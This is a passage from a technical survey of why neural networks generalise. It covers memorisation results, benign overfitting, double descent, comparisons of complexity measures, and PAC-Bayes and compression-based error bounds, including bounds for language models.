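Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which take only a few bits each. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks where any sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. The tasks are variants of predicting the next symbol in a sequence and assigning examples to clusters. The result holds for every training method and type of model.

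A simplified example shows why a learner might need to remember irrelevant details. Suppose each training example is a drawing with 1,000 black or white pixels. All drawings of one subtype share 100 of these pixels, and the other 900 are random. After seeing one drawing, a learner doesn't know which 100 pixels matter, so it has to remember all 1,000 to recognise the next drawing of that subtype. A second drawing would let it forget the roughly 450 pixels where the two differ. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds that memorisation is necessary in some tasks where examples are long lists of yes-or-no features and the learner has only one relevant example.

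If the 124 once-seen photographs in Feldman's setting were drawings of this kind, storing them would take about 124,000 bits. With 1,000 training examples, Xu and Raginsky's bound would then be about 6.6, although the actual gap is 0.11. CMI avoids this inflation because a drawing adds at most one bit, however many pixels it has, but it still has to include the memorised drawings.

These theorems show that accurate learning can require a great deal of information on some tasks. They don't show how often real tasks are like this, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether such results extend to typical datasets.

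### Harmless and necessary overfitting

A model can also store a lot of useless information without predicting much worse. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and co-authors described conditions under which a linear model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. They called this benign overfitting. The model fits the noise by adjusting its weights in directions that barely affect its predictions on new inputs.

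For example, suppose the labels depend on one strong feature with a variance of 1, plus noise. The model also has a million weak features, each with a variance of 1/100,000 and unrelated to the labels. We choose the smallest weights that fit all 1,000 training examples exactly.

The weak features have a combined variance of 10, which is small compared with the evidence that 1,000 examples give about the strong feature. The model therefore learns a weight for the strong feature that is only about 1% too small, and uses the weak features to fit the noise. Each training example has a nearly unique combination of weak features, so the model can adjust its prediction to fit one label with little effect on its predictions for the other examples. A new input has a different combination, and the 1,000 adjustments mostly cancel out. Together they change the prediction by about √(1,000/1,000,000),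 or 3%, of the typical noise in a label.

Anyone with the training inputs and the weights could recover every noisy label, so the weights hold all the noise. This shows that a model can predict well while holding much information, but not that it needs the information. If we redrew the weights of the weak features at random, keeping the same spread, the test error would hardly change, although the model would no longer fit its training set exactly. Achille and colleagues' definition would therefore count very little information if the penalty per bit were high enough. Feldman similarly points out that, in studies of this kind, methods that don't fit the noise do as well or better on the same problems.

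In other cases, a model has to fit its training set closely to perform as well as possible. In *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) proved this for kernel ridge regression, which describes some infinitely wide networks. The model combines a fixed set of patterns, and a ridge penalty limits how closely it fits the data. In their analysis, n training examples give the model n units of capacity to divide among the patterns, and a larger penalty leaves more of that capacity unused. If a share u is unused, the training error is about u² times the test error. A penalty that leaves 30% unused therefore gives a training error of about 9% of the test error.

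Simon and colleagues studied tasks where the strength of each pattern and its contribution to the correct answer both fall off as a power law. Such tasks have many weak patterns that still carry some signal, so a model that learns less than it could from the data loses accuracy. They showed that, under mild conditions on the power laws, a model can get close to the lowest possible test error only if its training error is far below its test error. When they tested standard image datasets with convolutional kernels, the data met these conditions, and test error was lowest when training error was close to zero.

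This can't be true of every task. If the labels are pure noise, the best prediction is a constant, and fitting the labels at all makes predictions worse. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which training real networks to zero error reduced their accuracy on sufficiently noisy tasks. Their theorem assumes that the patterns are fixed before training. Ordinary networks learn their own patterns and might not need to fit their training data so closely.

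## What happens when information and dimension are varied separately

Researchers have tested whether the information in the weights or the number of parameters matters in ordinary networks, since theorems and constructed tasks are not enough to determine this. They have restricted the information in a network of fixed size, and they have changed the size of a network and measured its test error.

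### Restricting information in a fixed network

Achille and Soatto trained the small AlexNet from the random-label experiment (about 1.4 million weights) on CIFAR-10, with their penalty of β per nat of information. They tried many values of β and several training set sizes, with both random and real labels. They used large batches and no weight decay so that the penalty would be the main limit on information.

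As Achille and Soatto's theory predicts, the network memorised random labels when β was below 1 and failed to fit them when β was above 1, regardless of the number of images. The paper shows the accuracies only as colour maps, interpolated between runs, so the switch may be less sharp than it looks. But they saw a similar switch with 10,000 random labels in the small AlexNet, an all-convolutional network and a ResNet. All three stopped fitting the labels before β reached 1, and the ResNet switched abruptly and close to 1.

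We can use the threshold to calculate how much information a fit requires. Fitting n labels in ten classes reduces cross-entropy by about 2.30n nats, and at the threshold this reduction equals β times the information. For random labels the threshold stays near 1, so the information must grow in proportion to n. If a fixed amount K were enough to fit any number of real labels, the threshold would instead rise with n, as 2.30n/K. With K at 20,000 nats, it would be 1.15 for 10,000 images and 5.75 for 50,000.

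Achille and Soatto found a wide range of β above 1 in which the network fitted real labels without overfitting. They report that the information sufficient for this levels off at a value that depends on the dataset but not much on the number of images. Test accuracy on real labels rose with the number of images and was higher near β = 1.

They also estimated the information in the weights directly, in networks trained on 30,000 images with β = 0.1. The information rose with the share of labels they randomised. Fully random labels added about 90,000 nats in total, or about 3 nats per image, which is somewhat more than the 2.30 nats in a ten-class label.

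Their last comparison comes closest to varying the two quantities separately. They trained the all-convolutional network on real CIFAR-10 labels, first with different numbers of filters (and therefore weights) and then with a fixed number of filters and different values of β. As the number of weights grew, test error levelled off and did not rise. As β changed, test error followed the U-shaped curve that textbooks describe. Networks with too little information in their weights underfitted, and those with too much overfitted.

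This supports the claim that information is the better measure of complexity. However, the runs with different numbers of filters used weight decay and no information penalty, and Achille and Soatto plotted only their test error. The larger networks may have held no more information than the smaller ones. If so, the experiment showed that ordinary training keeps the information from growing, more than it tested the effect of varying dimension at constant information.

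### Making networks larger

Novak and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings, from 1 to 65,536 units wide and from 2 to 65 layers deep. Of the 2,160 that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the best was about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Underfitting doesn't explain why the small networks did worse, since the best network's training loss was many orders of magnitude higher than that of networks with larger generalization gaps. The sample is biased, because small networks were more likely to finish training and the few networks of the maximum width all had a depth of 2.

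They also measured how much a network's output probabilities change when its input changes slightly. Less sensitive networks had smaller generalisation gaps on all the image datasets they tried. Random labels increased both the sensitivity and the gap, as did training on the full dataset at once instead of in small batches.

Novak and colleagues conjecture that a large network has many robust solutions because the data leave most of its weights undetermined, while a small network needs extreme weights to fit every example. They say this conjecture needs further investigation. If they are right, adding weights also changes which solution training finds.

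*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) found the same trend with width in a smaller experiment, using networks with one hidden layer trained on 100 to 60,000 handwritten digits. It reports that ten or fewer hidden units were enough to fit each training set, a surprisingly small number for 60,000 images, and that test error then fell steadily as the layer widened.

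### Double descent

In other experiments, as the number of weights grows, test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training set, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors named this pattern double descent in 2018, although Manfred Opper had described similar behaviour in 1995.

At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it may need extreme values to fit the noise in the labels. With more weights, many settings fit, and training can find a less extreme one. The pattern also appears outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* shows it in a linear model as well as a ResNet-18, and notes that Belkin and co-authors had already found it in random forests.

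In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors demonstrated double descent in modern networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of their experiments, in which they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Test error can also peak as training time increases. To cover such cases, Nakkiran and co-authors replaced the number of weights with effective capacity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly.

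More data can make a model worse if it brings the model to the point where it can only just fit the training data. Nakkiran studied this in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). Suppose a linear model has one weight for each of 100 independent features with variance 1. The squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the label noise has variance 0.25. The table gives the expected squared error on new examples, excluding label noise, so a model that always predicts zero would score 1. Without a penalty, we choose the smallest weights that fit the training data as well as possible. The tuned penalty adds 25 times the sum of the squared weights to the total training squared error, and its column uses a large-sample approximation.

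| Training examples | Error, no penalty | Sum of squared weights, no penalty | Error, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 3.78 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The model has 100 weights in every row. Without the penalty, both the error and the size of the weights peak when the number of examples is close to 100. With the penalty, the error always falls as the number of examples grows.

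Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that the test error of certain linear models never rises as we add data or enlarge the model, provided we tune the penalty on squared weights. They also found that a tuned penalty reduced the peak in test error for neural networks, but they have no proof for that case.

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), citing the 2019 work, reports that the double descent peak is most prominent with added label noise and weaker when training stops early. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. But Morris and colleagues found a peak in language models when the information in a limited training set was close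 to the models' capacity in bits.

Double descent gives little support to parameter counting, because a larger model does worse only over a limited range of sizes, and a suitable penalty can eliminate the effect without removing any weights. The 2025 paper adds that the peak appears when researchers measure complexity by the number of weights, which may be a poor choice for nonlinear models.

The second descent fits the information view better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that larger models in this range fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible, and that PAC-Bayes bounds can follow the curve. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also approaches the effect through data compression. But in the linear example the size of the weights follows the peak too, so double descent alone doesn't favour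 information over norms.

### Comparing many measures at once

If a measure of complexity explains generalisation, it should rank networks in order of their generalisation gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, which gave 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. The settings were batch size, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. With repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same cross-entropy, so that the ranking couldn't be predicted from differences in fit.

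Their score is Kendall's rank correlation. It is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher complexity also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap, so it runs from −1 to 1.

An overall score can be misleading when a measure captures the effect of only one setting. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that ranks networks of different depths perfectly but guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would score 0.36 across all pairs, despite being useless for six of the seven settings. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven, which lowers this measure's score to 0.11.

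| Measure | Only depth changes | Only width changes | All pairs | Average, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

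The number of weights ranked networks in the wrong order, as larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. The spectral bound did even worse. It multiplies the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch its input, so it grows quickly with depth. Norms also failed when only dropout changed, because more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. The best of the norms was the path norm, which sums the squared products of the weights along every route from input to output.

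The most successful measures depend on how much the weights can change before the network makes many training errors. The PAC-Bayes measure divides the squared norm of the weights by the variance of the noise that can be added to them while training error stays at or below 10%. This is roughly the KL divergence between a Gaussian prior centred on zero and a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights, so it is a crude estimate of the information in the weights. The best measure in the table uses the worst-case change to the weights instead of random noise, and scales the change to the size of each weight.

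These results favour flatness and information over parameter counting. However, the PAC-Bayes measure was slightly worse than chance at ranking networks that differed only in width, which is the most important comparison for separating information from dimension.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, objected that averages can hide complete failures. A theory that predicts the effect of depth correctly for some networks and backwards for others is wrong, even if its average is respectable. The team trained 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, and discarded 300 that failed to fit. They then tested 24 measures on pairs of networks that differed in one setting, ignoring differences in the generalization gap too small to distinguish from noise.

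Every measure failed. For each of the 24, there was at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction every time. The failures varied by setting:

- Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, but some norm-based bounds rose with more data in small networks.
- Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed.
- Most measures did badly on depth. One flatness measure predicted the effect of going from 3 to 4 blocks of layers but got 4 to 5 completely wrong.
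- Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width showed a clear difference in the gap, and no measure was reliable on those.

The width result is evidence against parameter counting even if no other measure predicts the gap successfully. Doubling the width of these networks roughly quadruples the number of weights, and in most comparisons this made no measurable difference to the gap. But the widths varied by no more than a factor of two, and all the networks had many more weights than they needed, so the experiment can't show what happens in much smaller networks.

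Dziugaite and colleagues did find the measures informative. Flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm were among the best at predicting the size of the gap. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found a similar ranking on medical images, with flatness and path measures the most reliable and one family of norms the least. Many measures again failed completely on at least one comparison.

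The two large studies disagree about depth on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues found several good measures, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than a coin flip. Most of the networks in the Jiang study used dropout, but none in the Dziugaite study did, and the Dziugaite study also filtered out noise. A measure's success may therefore depend on which networks the researchers chose to train.

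### Why these experiments don't isolate information

A penalty on information also changes how training proceeds. Jiang and colleagues point out that penalising any measure can make the loss harder to minimise, so a network may fail to fit because training got stuck. Ordinary training may also keep the measure low already, in which case adding the penalty would show no benefit even if the measure matters. We can't switch off this effect of ordinary training to get a clean comparison.

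Achille and Soatto's networks were sensitive to such details. With few training examples, the networks needed a higher learning rate to overfit, and Achille and Soatto made all the weights in a filter share one noise level to keep training stable. Optimisation problems alone are unlikely to have made three architectures switch near the predicted β, but they could more easily explain why test error on real labels rose at high β.

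A measure can also predict the generalisation gap without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The norm of its trained weights gives a valid bound on test error, but doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any prediction. The norm is low because the data are easy to separate, which is also why the classifier generalises. The information in a network's weights might likewise be low because the problem is easy, without being the cause of good generalisation.

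Estimates of information also depend on the prior and the type of noise, which makes networks of different widths especially hard to compare. Achille and Soatto's totals include an arbitrary constant. It cancels when we compare two networks of the same size, so the extra 3 nats per random label are meaningful, but it may not cancel when the networks have different numbers of weights.

A proper prior doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a network's output is its input times the sum of m weights, and the sum must be 1, give or take 1/16. Each weight has a Gaussian prior of variance 1/m, so the sum has a prior variance of 1 at any width. Specifying the sum takes 2.8 nats for any m, but only if the noise in the weights is correlated, so that an increase in one weight offsets a decrease in another. If the noise must be independent, as in most practical estimates, every weight needs high precision,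 and the total for Gaussian noise is about 2.27m + 0.5 nats. With 100 weights, that is 228 nats for a function that needs 2.8. An estimate of this kind could rise with width even if the network learned nothing more, which may partly explain why the PAC-Bayes measure ranked widths badly.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would vary width and information in a grid. Before training, researchers would fix a proper prior for each width, scaled so that random networks of every width produce similar outputs. They would then train networks with, for example, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights on the same 50,000 images. At each width, they would adjust β to reach several KL divergences, such as 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 nats, allowing the noise to be correlated between weights. They would compare only networks with the same training loss, and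 repeat the experiment with some labels randomised.

If information explains the gap, networks with the same KL divergence should have similar gaps at every width. If the number of weights matters in its own right, the gap should grow with width at constant KL divergence. Researchers could test the role of norms by comparing networks with the same KL divergence but different ratios of weight size to margin. They could test for a built-in preference for simple functions by changing the spread of the random starting weights and checking whether the gap changes at the same KL divergence.

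The PAC-Bayes bound leaves the result open. With 50,000 examples and 20,000 nats, it limits the gap to 45 percentage points. If the gap rose from 5 points in the smallest network to 30 in the largest, the bound would still hold, but information would not explain the increase.

The grid should also include a way of limiting information without a penalty. Training in a random subspace, as Li and colleagues did, caps the information at 32 bits per trained value, regardless of the network's width or the choice of prior. It restricts optimisation differently from noise in the weights, so if both methods gave the same pattern, a side effect of the penalty would be a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues fixed the target accuracy and measured how many trained values each network needed. The remaining step is to fix the number of trained values and measure how the gap changes with width.

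## Whether measured information is small enough to guarantee accuracy

A count of bits gives a useful guarantee only if the count is low. If a network labels all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly, the sharper form of the Occam bound guarantees a test error below 10% only if the network can be described in at most about 7,200 bits. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, so its description could use only one bit for every 229 weights.

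Researchers look for short descriptions in three ways. Hinton and van Camp's variational code adds noise to the weights and calculates a KL divergence. A second method compresses the weights into a small file by setting many of them to zero and rounding the rest. The third, the prequential code, transmits only labels, and the receiver works out the weights from them.

### Predicting each label before training on it

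In a prequential code, the sender and receiver start with the same training images, untrained network, training procedure and random seed. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, which takes 3.32 bits per label for ten classes. Both sides train the network on this block and use it to predict the next one. A label takes 0.15 bits if the network gave it a probability of 90%, and 6.6 bits if the network gave it 1%. Both sides then train on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for the next block. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender.

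In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared the three kinds of code on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The table gives the bits needed to send all the training labels. Figures marked "over" leave out the bits needed to correct the network's errors.

| Code | MNIST, bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | Test accuracy |
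|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no network | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed file of weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

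(The paper's text gives slightly different variational results: 24,100 bits on MNIST, and accuracies of 95.5% and 61.6%.)

The variational code produced long messages, even though it is optimised to make them short. Its shortest messages came from small networks with low accuracy, so someone who used only this code might conclude that accurate networks can't compress their data. Blier and Ollivier list several possible causes. Training may not find the best noise for the weights, independent Gaussian noise may be a poor description of which weights work, or even the exact Bayesian code may be long. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because several priors gave similar results.

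The prequential code also has a weakness, because a large network predicts poorly when it has seen few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed about 1,000 images before it could encode a new label in less than 3.32 bits, and 5,000 before the whole message was shorter than a plain list of labels. Switching between copies of the network that had trained for different lengths of time shortened the message.

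A short prequential code can't explain why a network generalises. The code length for each label is the network's loss on an example it hasn't yet trained on, so the total measures test performance over the course of training. Blier and Ollivier themselves attribute the code's efficiency to generalisation.

### True and false labels

Blier and Ollivier also trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, first with true labels and then with random ones, using the variational code as the training objective. With true labels, the message became much shorter than a plain list of the labels, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the message stayed as long as the plain list, and the weights held no information.

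They conclude that networks that fit random labels have learned nothing and hold no information. This is true of the network in their experiment, but not of one trained in the ordinary way, which has to store the labels it fits. The variational objective matches Achille and Soatto's with β = 1, and at that value memorising a random label does not lower the objective.

No other code could do better on random labels. There are 10^n ways to label n images with ten classes, and only enough short messages to encode a tiny share of them. Blier and Ollivier prove that, for any code, the chance of saving more than about δ bits on random labels is at most 2^(−δ).

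### Guarantees from noisy weights

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first guaranteed error bounds below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to classify whether each digit was below 5. After ordinary training, they gave every weight its own amount of Gaussian noise, then adjusted the weights and the noise together to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the KL divergence depended on how far each weight had moved from its starting value rather than how far it was from zero.

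| Network | Weights | KL divergence, bits | Limit on test error | Test error, noisy network | Test error, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 7,400 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 12,300 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 | 135% | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The smaller network has about 64 weights for every bit of information. The best known limits on the VC dimension of these networks were 26 million or more, too large to give any guarantee with 55,000 examples. The measure also separates true from random labels, as it must, given the random-label experiment.

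The guarantee gets weaker as the network grows, even though the original network's test error falls slightly. This may be partly because the noise is independent for each weight. Dziugaite and Roy also point out that larger networks have more symmetries, which their calculation ignores, so the true KL divergence might be much lower.

The random-label result suggests how loose the measurement can be. The noisy network got about 11% of its random training labels wrong. Fitting 55,000 random yes-or-no labels that well requires about 27,000 bits, less than a tenth of the estimate.

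### Guarantees from compressed files

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard methods to compress LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights. They set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and encoded the positions and values in a file of 8.1 KiB. Because the network still worked with a little noise in its remaining weights, the bits-back argument saved another 1.9 KiB. The resulting size of 51,000 bits guaranteed an error of at most 46% on all ten MNIST digits.

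Zhou and colleagues compressed a small MobileNet trained on ImageNet from 5.93 MiB to an effective size of 350 KiB, or 2.9 million bits. At that size, the guarantee was a test error of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. The network's error on validation images was about 40% before its weights were rounded. They estimate that a useful guarantee for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would require compressing it to about 30 KiB.

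They also proved a partial converse. If a learner does better on its training examples than on new ones, its errors can help identify which examples it trained on, so the entropy of its weights must grow with the amount of overfitting and the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster under heavy compression, but all of them, including the one trained on completely random labels, tolerated the loss of half their weights.

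Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, designed the training around the file. They trained networks in a random subspace, like Li and colleagues, and let training choose both the k adjustable numbers and the m values to which it rounded them. If H is the average number of bits needed to say which value each number takes, the description has at most about

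kH + m(16 + log₂ k) + 2 bits.

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the list of values and how often each occurs. Suppose we need 2,900 adjustable numbers, the dimension that Li and colleagues found for LeNet on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, they take 92,800 bits, which limits the gap to 80 points. If the network stays as accurate when each number takes one of eight values, encoded in an average of 2.5 bits, the description shrinks to about 7,500 bits, which limits the gap to 23 points.

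The table compares their limits on test error with the best earlier limits they list for a prior fixed before seeing the data. For the last column, they trained the prior on part of the data and computed the limit on the rest. Earlier researchers had used this method to reach limits of 1.5% on MNIST, 38% on Fashion-MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Best earlier limit, prior fixed before the data | New limit, prior fixed before the data | New limit, prior trained on part of the data |
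|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 49.1% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the last column explains less, although its results look far better. A prior trained on half the images is already a good classifier, and testing it on the other half without further training gives a guarantee about as strong as the full calculation does. The bound then mostly reflects a validation error, and the KL divergence leaves out whatever the network learned from the first half.

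They find the bounds with a fixed prior more informative because these change with the structure of the data. When they shuffled the pixels of the images, the networks became harder to compress and the bound rose. Networks were easier to compress and the bound fell when they started from a network trained on other images, or when they built rotational symmetry into a network that had to recognise rotated digits.

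### Guarantees for language models

Lotfi and co-authors extended the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). Training in a random subspace didn't compress these models enough, so they combined it with low-rank changes to the weights. This produced the first useful bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. Larger models had better bounds, which Lotfi and co-authors took to disprove the claim that these models are "simply better at regurgitating their training data". The bounds show that the compressed models learned general patterns, but an uncompressed model could learn these and also memorise text.

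The follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), reports that the earlier bounds worked only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. One cause was that the bounds treated each document as a single example. Suppose a model's description takes 10 megabytes and its training text has 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. The square-root form limits the gap to 167 points when each document is an example, but would limit it to about 5 if each token were an example.

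Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof uses an inequality for sequences in which each token may depend on those before it. The resulting bound limits the average error in predicting the next token after the contexts in the training text, a weaker guarantee than one for new documents. Accepting this weaker guarantee lets the method cover models with up to 70 billion parameters and requires much less compression.

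*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) examines how such bounds change as models grow. If developers increase parameters and training tokens in proportion, parameters per token stay roughly constant. At 20 tokens per parameter and 4 bits per parameter, for example, a description of the weights takes 0.2 bits per token at every model size. Any improvement must therefore come from the bound's other two components, the variance of the loss between tokens and the accuracy lost by rounding the weights. Both fall as models grow, so the bound on the generalization gap shrinks.

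Developers who train a model on each token only once can already measure its loss on new text during training, so the result is more useful as a possible explanation of the effect of scale. It connects the generalization gap to how well large models tolerate rounding of their weights.

### From the copy to the original network

Most of these guarantees apply to a noisy or compressed copy of the network. For image classifiers, we can fairly easily extend them to the original. If the original and the copy disagree on a share q of new images, the original's error is at most the copy's error plus q. We can estimate q from new images without labels. If the two disagree on 2% of 10,000 new images, we can be 95% confident that q is below 3.3%, so an error limit of 16% for the copy becomes about 19% for the original. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) derives a guarantee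 for the original network theoretically.

Labelled test images are a better way to measure a network's accuracy than a PAC-Bayes bound. Dziugaite and Roy got an upper limit on error of about 3% from test images, compared with 16% or more from the PAC-Bayes bound. The bounds are useful mainly as evidence about why networks generalise, and even a tight bound may not be enough to explain that.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that a measure which explains generalisation should change when generalisation changes and otherwise stay the same. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Fashion-MNIST and made small changes to the optimiser or learning rate that hardly affected test error. With the smallest training sets, the path norm moved from about 100,000 to below 1 and back. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights was more stable, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST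 and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on these datasets differ greatly. They also argue that both parts of Lotfi and colleagues' bound, the training error and the complexity term, fail such tests.

One PAC-Bayes bound did rank the three datasets correctly, and it also tracked the effects of label noise and of more training data. It uses the probability that random weights fit the training set, which also measures a network's built-in preference for simple functions. But the bound doesn't account for the optimiser, and Zhang and Louis calculate it with an approximation that can't represent feature learning. It therefore can't explain differences that arise from training.

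### Where uniform convergence fails

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a more basic problem in 2019. Many bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every classifier in some set at once. Shrinking the set can tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a task where the bound stays loose even when the set contains only classifiers that training is likely to produce.

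In a version of their example, each input has one signal feature, which always points towards the correct label, and a million noise features, which are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on 1,000 examples. We can choose the scales so that the signal contributes 1 to the output in the correct direction, while a training example's own noise contributes 2 because the weights have partly memorised it. The noise from the other examples adds or subtracts about 0.06.

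| Input | From the signal | From its own noise | Output towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 1 | 0 | about 1, correct |
| Training example | 1 | 2 | about 3, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 1 | −2 | about −1, wrong |

The classifier makes no errors in training and almost none on new inputs, so the gap between its training and test error is close to zero. Reversing the noise in all 1,000 training examples gives a training set that was exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound computed from the reversed set must also cover this classifier, since training could easily have produced it. The classifier's error is 100% on the reversed set and about zero on new inputs, so the bound must be at least about 100 percentage points.

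The best reply comes from Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, who argued in 2020 for applying uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the original model. In this example, we can delete all the noise weights and keep only the sign of the signal weight, which takes one bit. The Occam bound then limits the stand-in's error to 0.4%, and the original agrees with the stand-in on practically every new input. So the example shows that a bound can fail if it covers everything the weights memorised, but it doesn't rule out bounds for compressed stand-ins. We still have to show that the stand-in and the original agree, which is easy here but harder for a real network.

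### Why no bound is tight for every source

Michael Gastpar and co-authors proved in 2023 that, for overparameterised models, no bound on error calculated only from the training set and the trained classifier can be tight for every source of data and every training algorithm. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and a classifier fits all 1,000 examples in its training set. It may be right about the other 999,000 inputs, or their labels may be coin flips, in which case it is wrong about half of them. The training set and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the bound must be the same. A bound high enough for the coin flips is about 50 percentage points too high for the other case.

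Making the bound depend on the training algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem. Gastpar et al. showed that if an algorithm is accurate on certain sources, no bound for it can be tight on all of them.

A compression bound is designed to be tight for classifiers with short descriptions. If a classifier has a 100-bit description, the chance that any rule this short fits 1,000 coin-flip labels is about 2^(−900), so the bound can safely ignore that possibility. In exchange, it is loose when the correct rule has no short description, even if the learner finds that rule.

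Wilson defended these bounds in 2025 by arguing that they already account for much of what seems mysterious about deep learning. They place no direct penalty on the number of rules a network could represent, so a very large model can have a good guarantee if the solution it finds fits the data and compresses well. This is a good answer to Gastpar and co-authors, because nobody needs a bound that is tight for every conceivable source. But it doesn't answer Zhang and Louis, who complain that the bounds fail to track differences on familiar images. It also doesn't explain why training finds compressible solutions.

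### Whether compression implies generalisation

Yang and colleagues returned to the prequential code, hoping to measure information without choosing a prior. They define its regret as the length of the prequential message minus the final network's total loss on the same training labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between the learning curve and the level the final network reaches.

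Let y be the training labels, x the images and w the trained weights. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average,

regret ≥ I(w;y|x) + KL(p(y|x)‖q(y|x)),

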